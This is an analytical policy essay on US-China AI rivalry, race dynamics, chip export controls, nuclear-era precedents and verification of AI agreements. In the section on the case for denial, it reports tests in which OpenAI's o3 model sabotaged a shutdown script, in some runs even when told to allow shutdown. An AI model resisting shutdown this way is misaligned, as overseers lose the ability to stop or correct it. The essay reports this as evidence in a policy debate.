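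The Chinese account is vaguer still and does not mention military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Neither side has explained how the understanding will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Without a published text, neither government could easily show that the other had broken it. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a person or a program had chosen to fire.

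In November 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding goes further and covers conventional operations, and the two countries' leaders reached it in the same week that the United States tightened its chip controls.

Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. He may well be right, because it does not require either army to give up anything it wants. No government is known to be planning to let software start a war by itself. A promise that requires so little could last for decades, even with very little fear to sustain it.

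### When both sides fear the same disaster

Loss of control is a different problem, because a state that wins the race could still lose everything. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams with different levels of capability compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of precautions from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The probability that the world then avoids disaster equals the winner's level of precautions, s.

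Each team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

For two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions work out as

s = Δ / e

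up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is the leader's advantage in capability. If the leader were any more careful, the other team could overtake it by cutting corners and would want to do so. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. It falls to 50 percent if enmity is 0.4, and at 0.2 or below the leader can afford every precaution.

Both teams know about the danger and race anyway, because they mind losing. A government that fears losing the race has high enmity in this sense, so it may risk losing control of AI even if it fears that outcome.

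Information about capabilities can add to the danger. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both, the average chance is 67 percent, because a team that finds its rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024), the effect of information depends on the kind of race. One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a leader that learns it is far ahead can slow down.

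Armstrong and his colleagues let the teams choose how carefully to race, but not whether to race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman considered the option of stopping. People who favour a race tend to believe that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argued that if this is true, racing is dangerous, because a rival that saw itself losing might attack before the leader finished. A system that powerful would also be hard for its makers to control, and whoever did control it might escape democratic checks at home.

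Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather stop if the other stops too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would rather race whatever the other does.

An example with invented numbers shows how belief in a shared danger turns one into the other. If both states hold back, each gets 0. A state that races alone gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gets ahead and each loses 2. If control of the AI is lost, each state loses 100. The chance of this is the same whether one state races or both do. The first number in each pair is A's average result and the second is B's.

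| Choices | No danger of losing control | 20% chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A races, B holds back | 10, −10 | −12, −28 |
| A holds back, B races | −10, 10 | −28, −12 |
| Both race | −2, −2 | −21.6, −21.6 |

Without the danger of disaster, A and B each do better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. With a 20 percent chance of disaster, A gets 0 if both hold back but loses 12 by racing alone, so each side would hold back if it expected the other to. If B races, A still prefers to race, since it would lose 21.6 by racing and 28 by holding back. In this example, once the chance of disaster passes about 9 percent, each side does better by holding back if the other does.

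A state might even stay out of the race while its rival continues, if joining would make disaster much more likely. If B is racing and A's entry would raise the chance of disaster from 20 percent to more than about 27 percent, A does better to stay out.

Belief in a shared danger also changes the rule for a single member. Denying chips to one rival does little to prevent loss of control, so q is small. But if two leading states each hold back only while the other does, either can restart the race by breaking the limit, so q is high for both. This holds only while nobody else can build the same system. A third capable state would also have to hold back, as would any company that its government could not control.

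### How doubt restarts the race

Two governments can both believe in the danger and still race if each is unsure whether the other will hold back. With the same payoffs, government A does better by holding back only if it is confident enough that government B will too.

| A's estimate of the chance of disaster | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | A races even if it is certain |
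| 10% | 88% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 30% | 20% |

The smaller the danger seems, the more trust A needs. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that analysts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone at 10 percent over the next decade. Two officials could read the same warnings, settle on 5 and 20 percent, and recommend opposite policies without either being unreasonable.

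A may also doubt that B believes in the danger. Suppose both governments put the chance of disaster at 10 percent, but each sees a 20 percent chance that the other dismisses the danger. Each can then be at most 80 percent sure that the other will hold back, less than the 88 percent it needs to hold back itself. So both race, though both would have held back if each had known that the other shared its view.

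Promises do little to remove this doubt. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player who benefits from the other's cooperation, whatever the player itself does, has a reason to promise cooperation whatever it plans to do. In the example, A gains if B holds back, whether or not A intends to race, so A would promise to hold back either way and B learns nothing from the promise. B would learn more from a step that sets A back, such as stopping one of A's own companies from training a model.

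A growing prize can eventually have the same effect as doubt. Once the amount that a lone racer gains and the other state loses rises from 10 to more than 25, a 20 percent chance of disaster no longer deters A, even if A is certain that B will hold back. At 15 percent growth a year, the rate in the earlier coalition example, this would take between six and seven years. Rivals who had agreed to stop would then face the same problem as the distant supplier in that example, whose fear stayed constant while its costs rose. The danger may also grow, since the systems that make the prize larger may be harder to control.

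Katzke and Futerman's argument is most persuasive to officials who expect superintelligence to be a decisive weapon. Officials who think winning means getting the world to build on American chips do not expect such a weapon, so they have no particular reason to fear the trap. To change their minds, someone would first have to convince them that the technology is much more powerful than they think.

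### Do governments hold this fear?

Xi has spoken about the danger repeatedly. Greminger notes that on 16 July 2026 Xi called for measures to prevent AI risks. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). He used almost the same words in Shenzhen eight weeks later, so this looks like settled policy.

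The policy's purpose is less clear. A government with much less computing power than its rival would gain from a general slowdown, whatever it thought of the danger. "Human control" may also have a particular meaning in a country whose AI rules mainly protect political order. China encourages the spread of models that nobody can recall. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A government that seriously expected such models to escape human control would probably restrict them more, although it might think today's versions are still safe to release.

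American officials have accepted part of the same argument. On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that new kinds of risk management would be needed as the technology advances. Trump's statements on AI risk have varied too much to show a settled belief.

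Companies have provided better evidence than either government, because some of them gave something up. ABC News reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and Sam Altman reduced the pace of OpenAI's development. Neither waited for a Chinese company to do the same. But Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. A company that fears its own systems can slow down for a while, but probably not for long unless its rivals slow down too.

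### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about shared dangers. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September, officials held their first dialogue on AI under the current arrangement, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had already held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024.

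At the end of Xi's state visit that month, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical descriptions of the plans. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". The Chinese statement did not use Trump's preferred term, although the White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

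Neither part of the agreement limits what anyone may build. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

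Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose. He expected it to prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Testing is a sensible subject to begin with because better tests could make precautions less burdensome for both countries, and officials can discuss how to test a model without revealing how capable their best one is. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous.

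The incident channel could also reduce doubt about what the other side believes. Reporting a serious failure in one of its own systems would embarrass a government and might reveal a weakness, so it would have little reason to do so unless it took the danger seriously. A report would therefore be more convincing than a speech. But the embarrassment and the risk of revealing a weakness may also lead both governments to keep quiet.

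Some commentators compare the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline did not limit any weapons, but less than two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Frightened rivals can thus move quickly from talking to accepting limits, but these rivals had already been negotiating over tests for years, and each could detect most of the banned explosions from its own territory.

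The Super Intelligence Dialogue has moved more slowly. The governments promised another exchange in November, and Bessent said beforehand that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Neither government has published results from it, apart from the leaders' general remarks and the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described.

The dialogue also began as part of talks about tariffs and investment, which may make it fragile. If the trade truce collapses, officials could lose their regular chance to discuss AI, or one side could suspend the dialogue to put pressure on the other. China has kept the UN open as an alternative. Its foreign ministry said in September that it would continue talking to the United States but regarded the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*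 (2026).

### Winning as the aim

American leaders still describe winning as the main purpose of AI policy. In July 2026 Trump said of the AI race, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," according to GCSP. In September, shortly before agreeing to the dialogue, he told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

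Bessent has tried to reconcile the two aims. After Shenzhen, he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports. This argument treats dangerous models mainly as a Chinese problem to be solved with better American models, so it gives the United States no reason to restrain its own laboratories. An official in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the United States would not stop even if China did.

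Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. So far they have agreed only to measures that don't restrict that competition. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the main issue left unresolved from their Shenzhen meeting is tariffs.

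## Does fear favour denial by a bloc over agreements open to all?

The American and Chinese governments now discuss the dangers of AI, but the costliest AI limits in force are still those the United States and its allies impose on China. Some analysts expect fear of a rival to lead to this, arguing that a frightened government can withhold technology from an enemy more easily than it can sign an agreement with one.

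### The case for denial

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) makes this case in full. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. Their argument has four steps.

1. The danger comes from a particular state. The United States and China want different world orders, and each sees AI as a means of getting its way.
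2. An enemy will cheat on mutual limits. American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. China is also behind, so it would gain from slowing everyone else down.
3. Denial does not need the enemy's consent. The United States can restrict exports by its own decision.
4. A few suppliers can act together more easily than all the world's governments. Western and allied countries hold most of the chips, tools and expertise, and Washington can put pressure on allies who waver.

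Dodge and Hochberg conclude that the United States should withhold hardware, cloud access, software and talent from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while developing its own AI as fast as possible.

The first step fits fear of losing the race and fear of a rival's army, but it fits fear of losing control of AI poorly. Dodge and Hochberg describe tests in which Palisade Research tried to shut down OpenAI's o3 model. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg take this as a reason to stop advanced AI from spreading. But o3 is an American model, so keeping chips from China does not make it safer.

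The expectation of cheating has plenty of support. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But Chinese officials could make a similar complaint about the United States, which left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were reporting that Iran had complied.

Some of the evidence Dodge and Hochberg cite against a treaty counts equally against denial. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men who had allegedly misled sellers about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least eleven Chinese organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg argue that such leaks show how hard it would be to enforce a treaty. But to deny chips to China, a coalition also has to be able to find out where its chips go, and that ability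 would solve part of the problem of verifying a treaty.

The United States could begin denying China chips in October 2022 without China's consent, but denial cannot continue for long without the consent of many others, beginning with the Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Washington needs help from these countries' customs officers and police to catch smugglers. Three of the five governments had joined a new Chinese-led AI organization four months before the rule.

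A small group is usually easier to hold together, but the reliability of its members matters more than their number. Suppose a coalition has five indispensable suppliers, each with an independent 3 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all five stay for ten years is 22 percent. Adding a sixth, equally reliable member reduces it to 16 percent, while adding one with a 20 percent chance of leaving each year reduces it to 2 percent. Dodge and Hochberg would consider China the less reliable kind of member.

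If China learns to make advanced chips in quantity, it will become a pivotal supplier itself, and limits on those chips will work only if it takes part. The case for a bloc is therefore strongest while China still depends on foreign technology.

### The security dilemma

Denial may also shorten that period. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz described the underlying problem, which he called the security dilemma. A state tries to make itself safer, its rival feels less safe and responds, and the first state ends up no safer. In 1978 Robert Jervis added that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI chips largely meet the second condition, because the same chip can help design a medicine or a missile.

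The American government says it wants to keep chips out of Chinese weapons, but Chinese leaders say its aim is much broader. In March 2023 Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China. When the new American rule came out in November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries, Xinhua reports. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures to protect China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests," according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

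These statements are partly bargaining, since a government that wants the controls lifted has reason to call them unjust. Spending is better evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. In 2024 the government set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, more than the first two combined. But China started the first fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan already called for far more domestic chips. The controls therefore probably accelerated a search for substitutes that was already under way, because Chinese companies that had preferred foreign chips now needed domestic ones.

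The speed of substitution affects how long the coalition's own members have a reason to enforce. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years. In the earlier rule for a single member, this would make q, the share of the danger that enforcement removes, fall by half every h years. A member with no outside incentive then keeps enforcing for

T = ln(qL / g₀) / (ln(1 + r) + ln 2 / h)

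years, where q is its starting value. The leader in the earlier example would have stayed until year 10 if the others had too. With a half-life of ten years it gives up in year 7, and with a half-life of five it gives up in year 5, although it is as afraid as ever.

That may still be long enough for people who expect powerful AI very soon. Anthropic, which supports tighter controls on the Chinese companies it competes with, has published two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects "transformative" systems. It calls the existing controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes and the copying of American models' outputs. If its forecast is right, a coalition that lasts five years will have served most of its purpose.

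It is less clear whether denial makes later agreement harder. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions during the Geneva talks of May 2024. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were hampering joint work on AI's risks. But Xi and Trump reached their understanding on military AI three days after the new chip rule came out. Denial evidently does not prevent an agreement that requires little of either side, but nobody has yet tried to negotiate a more demanding one.

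The security dilemma also assumes that both states mainly want to be safe. Dodge and Hochberg believe that China wants to overturn the existing order and is planning to invade Taiwan. If they are right, lifting the controls would strengthen China without reassuring it. Someone who thinks China mostly fears American domination will expect lifting them to reassure it.

### Rivals who feared the same outsiders

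The Cold War shows that rivals can agree on strict limits when both fear someone else. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. American officials worried about China, which tested a bomb the next year, and about the many countries that might follow. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany, because an American plan might have given it a share in NATO's nuclear weapons. After the United States dropped that plan, the two governments presented identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in August 1967.

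The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, at the height of the Vietnam War, and came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they could obtain civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognized nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every state has since joined, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

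The superpowers declared their shared interest and also enforced it. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed the report, both governments and several others pressed South Africa to stop, and it abandoned the preparations.

This fear centred on third parties because neither superpower could do much about the other. Both already had thousands of nuclear weapons and could survive an attack well enough to retaliate. Another nuclear state would have created new ways for a war to start and reduced both superpowers' influence over their allies. The treaty also required them to give up very little, since it put no numerical limit on their own arsenals. That it has lasted so long shows that rivals can jointly restrain others for decades, which is much easier than restraining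 themselves.

An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed because the two sides were so unequal. It would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the United States would have surrendered its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Benjamin Boudreaux and others, concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. It also argues that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

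By that reasoning, denial postpones an agreement because it postpones equality. But equality may be less stabilizing for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. Two countries with secure arsenals gained little from building faster, while in the race models described earlier, two closely matched AI developers take more risks.

India's nuclear test of May 1974 led to a second arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India had made the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water, both intended for peaceful purposes. In 1975, seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on stricter export rules. The group now has 48 members, including Russia and, since 2004, China. Like CoCom, it is a club of suppliers, but it includes the main rivals and aims its limits at all countries other than the recognized nuclear powers.

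In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognized nuclear powers and to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India would not accept such inspections or join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the members exempted it in September 2008, after it promised to separate its civilian and military nuclear programmes and repeated its pledge not to test nuclear weapons.

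The Bush administration pushed the exemption through against objections from countries such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. The administration wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell reactors. The group's members still feared the spread of nuclear weapons, but several now had something to gain from India, whose test had led them to form the group. China soon went ahead with more reactors for Pakistan, India's rival. Other members objected, but the exemption for India had made China's move harder to oppose.

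### Who would be the outsider for AI?

Terrorists and criminals are the closest equivalent. Neither the United States nor China wants a private group to have an AI system that can help design a virus or disable a power grid. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) argues that such dangers call for a response spread across many countries, because capable systems can run on consumer hardware and offensive cyber tools need little infrastructure.

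The same facts make this fear harder to act on than fear of nuclear proliferation. A reactor is large and its fuel is dangerous to handle, whereas anyone can copy the open models that China encourages. American companies sell access to their best models, some of which are also dangerous. Dodge and Hochberg note that an Anthropic model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in April 2026. To keep such abilities from terrorists, both governments would have to restrict their own companies, so the limit would burden them more than the NPT did.

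The United States and China have less of a shared reason to fear smaller states, because they are competing to supply them with AI and each would gain influence if a smaller state adopted its technology. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, argues that most states are not in the same race. They can get good enough AI without building the best models, because open models have usually caught up within months. It would therefore be hard to persuade them to accept an AI version of the NPT in return for technology they can already download.

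The superpowers once competed to supply nuclear technology too. In the 1950s they helped other countries build research reactors, but they tightened the rules after India's 1974 nuclear test showed that such exports could contribute to a bomb. A disaster caused with an exported or open AI model might likewise lead suppliers to tighten their rules.

An uncontrolled AI system would be a different kind of outsider, because it would threaten whichever country built it. To prevent one, the rivals would have to restrain themselves, which they did not do under the NPT. They would also have to agree that the danger exists. By 1968 the Soviet Union and the United States had watched hundreds of nuclear explosions, but officials who doubt that AI will escape human control can point out that none has done so on a large scale.

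### Whom the current proposals include

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known proposal for a bloc. Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* (2024) quotes his plan for a coalition of democracies that would secure "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by developing AI quickly and delaying its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority to pressure its rivals and offer to share the benefits of AI with them, until they preferred accepting the offer to competing. Amodei returned to the idea in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai summarizes as a call for a trusted coalition of the United States and its allies to share AI supplies and tighten chip controls.

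Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote his essay as a reply to Amodei. He calls the contest a "suicide race" because he thinks people are closer to building AI that matches human abilities than to controlling it, so both sides would lose if either finished first. He proposes that each country instead adopt safety standards for its own protection, much as it does for medicines, and ban systems that nobody can show to be controllable. The United States and China could then align their standards and press other countries to follow.

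Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combine rivalry with cooperation in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They expect each major power to threaten sabotage against any rival that tries to dominate through superintelligence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states.

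In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is estimated to have needed, and require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Members could use sabotage or military force to stop a prohibited project.

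China's own project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. By August 2026 it had 37 members, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The members include Russia, Iran, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States or any EU country.

| Proposal | Who takes part | Whose AI it limits | What would keep members enforcing |
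|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies first, others later | The rivals' | Military protection and access to the coalition's AI |
| Tegmark's standards | Each country alone, then the United States and China together | Everyone's | Each government's wish to protect its own people |
| "Superintelligence Strategy" | The major powers, as rivals | Any bid for dominance, and terrorists' | Fear of sabotage and of terrorists |
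| The institute's draft | A coalition led by the United States and China, open to others | Everyone's | Fear of losing control, inspections and the threat of force |
| WAICO | Any state that wishes to join | Nobody's | Training, technology and trade |

WAICO is open to all but sets no limits, so it is not a universal agreement in the sense used here. SESEC reports that its priorities are to train people in poorer countries, match suppliers with buyers and support the UN. In November 2026 China became the first member to formally approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO could last a long time, since its members can gain a lot from it without having to enforce much. Dodge and Hochberg see the project as a way for Beijing to set the rules while appearing cooperative. Even if it serves that purpose, it could also give China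 a forum to propose real limits later.

Broad agreement seems to come most easily when states have little to give up. Turobov and his colleagues studied 1,041 policy documents from bodies such as the UN, NATO and the African Union. They found similar priorities, including data protection, preparing workers for change and making automated decisions accountable, none of which would require a major power to give up an advantage.

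Amodei's coalition offers its members more tangible rewards than the other limits do, so it could survive some decline in fear. Its weakness is that it requires a race. Alex Amadori, replying to the June essay, argues that a democratic coalition in the lead would still face pressure to cut corners, and that only worldwide limits on development would remove that pressure. Amodei himself called for slower development three months later.

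Tegmark's plan avoids the problem of trust at the start, because a government can ban something that endangers its own people without a rival's promise to do the same. But the comparison with drug safety is misleading in one respect, because a country that approves medicines slowly does not fear that a faster neighbour will dominate it. As long as American officials have that fear about AI, they are likely to treat strict standards as a handicap.

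The threat of sabotage in "Superintelligence Strategy" needs no treaty, so there is no coalition to break up. It depends on each side knowing how close the other is to advanced AI and not mistaking sabotage for the start of a war. The institute's draft would address the danger more directly, but the institute acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. The draft would also subject the most frightened governments to inspection by their rival.

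### Trading denial for a wider agreement

A bloc could begin with denial and later offer access in exchange for limits. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, is close to this. Participating states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits and withhold the inputs needed to build it from other states. Any government that wanted chips would have a reason to join and to keep the rules.

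Missile technology provides a precedent. In 1987 the United States and six allies began to coordinate limits on missile exports. Russia, which was outside the group, had agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, and Washington imposed sanctions in 1992. The next year Russia agreed to withhold the technology, and gained access to the market for satellite launches and a part in the space station. It joined the missile group in 1995. Unlike China today, Russia was then poor and friendly to the West.

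For AI, the bloc would have to give up some of its lead and accept the same limits on American laboratories as on Chinese ones. It could start with reversible concessions. Suppliers can ship chips to monitored data centres each month and suspend shipments if inspectors find a violation. An EUV machine would be a poor first concession because the bloc could not take it back.

Trading denial for a treaty is difficult to time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Denial is worth 20 billion a year to the bloc and costs China 40 billion, and both figures halve every five years as China finds substitutes. A treaty with equal limits would cost China 15 billion a year and be worth 12 billion to the bloc. Until about year 7, China would accept the treaty in exchange for an end to denial, because denial costs it more than the treaty would. The bloc prefers denial until nearly year 4, so the two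 sides can agree only during the three years or so in between.

Fear of losing the race can eliminate this period. If it doubles the value of denial to the bloc, the bloc will not accept the treaty until after year 8, when China no longer wants it. Fear of losing control of AI can make the period start earlier, because it raises the value of limits that bind everyone. If the treaty were worth more than 20 billion to the bloc, the two sides could agree at once.

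Members of the bloc would also disagree about when to trade away their controls. The Netherlands and South Korea would probably welcome an early agreement because they would recover sales. Taiwan would have more reason to object, since chips for China could strengthen an army that threatens it. The United States has already traded some of its controls for rare earths and a share of the H200 revenue, and it cannot offer China the same concessions again in return for inspections.

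Congress could make it even harder to trade away the controls by writing them into law. In 1974 it denied normal trade terms to Communist countries that restricted emigration. Russians could emigrate freely by the early 1990s, but Congress did not lift the trade restriction on Russia until 2012. A similar law on chips would help keep the controls in place under a president who wanted to sell, but it would also constrain a president who wanted to negotiate.

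### Verification instead of trust

Inspections let a government accept limits without believing the other side's promises. In the earlier example of two states deciding whether to race, if the chance of disaster was 10 percent, each needed to be 88 percent sure that the other would hold back. If the example included inspectors, they might discover a secret project early enough for the other state to resume its own work and catch up.

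| Chance of discovering a secret project in time | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 90% | 42% |

In that example, doubts about the other side's beliefs left each government at most 80 percent sure, so both raced. Inspectors with a 50 percent chance of success would be enough to change that. Inspections can also deter a government that does not believe in the danger. With the same payoffs, such a government gains 10 by racing alone and loses 2 if the other side catches up, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds 83 percent.

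Soviet behaviour fits this reasoning fairly well. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret bioweapons programme. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which had intrusive inspections, the Soviet Union and the United States destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Those inspections ended in 2001, and the United States later accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Politics also mattered, since Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race, but the pattern is a reason to doubt any AI agreement that relies on promises.

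Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" for AI because the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They say Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that contains this argument. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more hopeful because they consider a narrower task, checking only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months.

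Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared data centre was doing what its owner said, and that no large undeclared ones existed. Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence that could each work largely independently:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
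- national intelligence agencies

The last three need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain. A government could probably evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Fear of losing control of AI supports a limit on the size of models that anyone may train, and inspectors may one day be able to confirm that nobody is exceeding it. They would find it much harder to show that an army is not using a finished model to choose targets, because using a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A government that mainly fears a rival's military AI therefore has better reason to prefer denial, even if it would accept a verified limit on training.

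Baker and colleagues suggest that checks on how buyers use chips could also replace blanket bans on exports to particular countries. American companies could then sell more chips while the controls still served their security purpose. A similar arrangement could let the Netherlands recover some of the trade whose loss makes enforcement expensive. A coalition that developed these checks to enforce denial would therefore have much of what it needed for a wider agreement.

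Fear is also an obstacle to inspections. The Soviet Union rejected them for decades because it regarded inspectors as spies, and an American laboratory would have similar worries about Chinese inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose devices that check compliance without revealing models or data, but both governments would have to confirm that the devices contained no hidden means of spying. Engineers from the two countries would need to design and test them together, starting years before their leaders were ready to sign an agreement.
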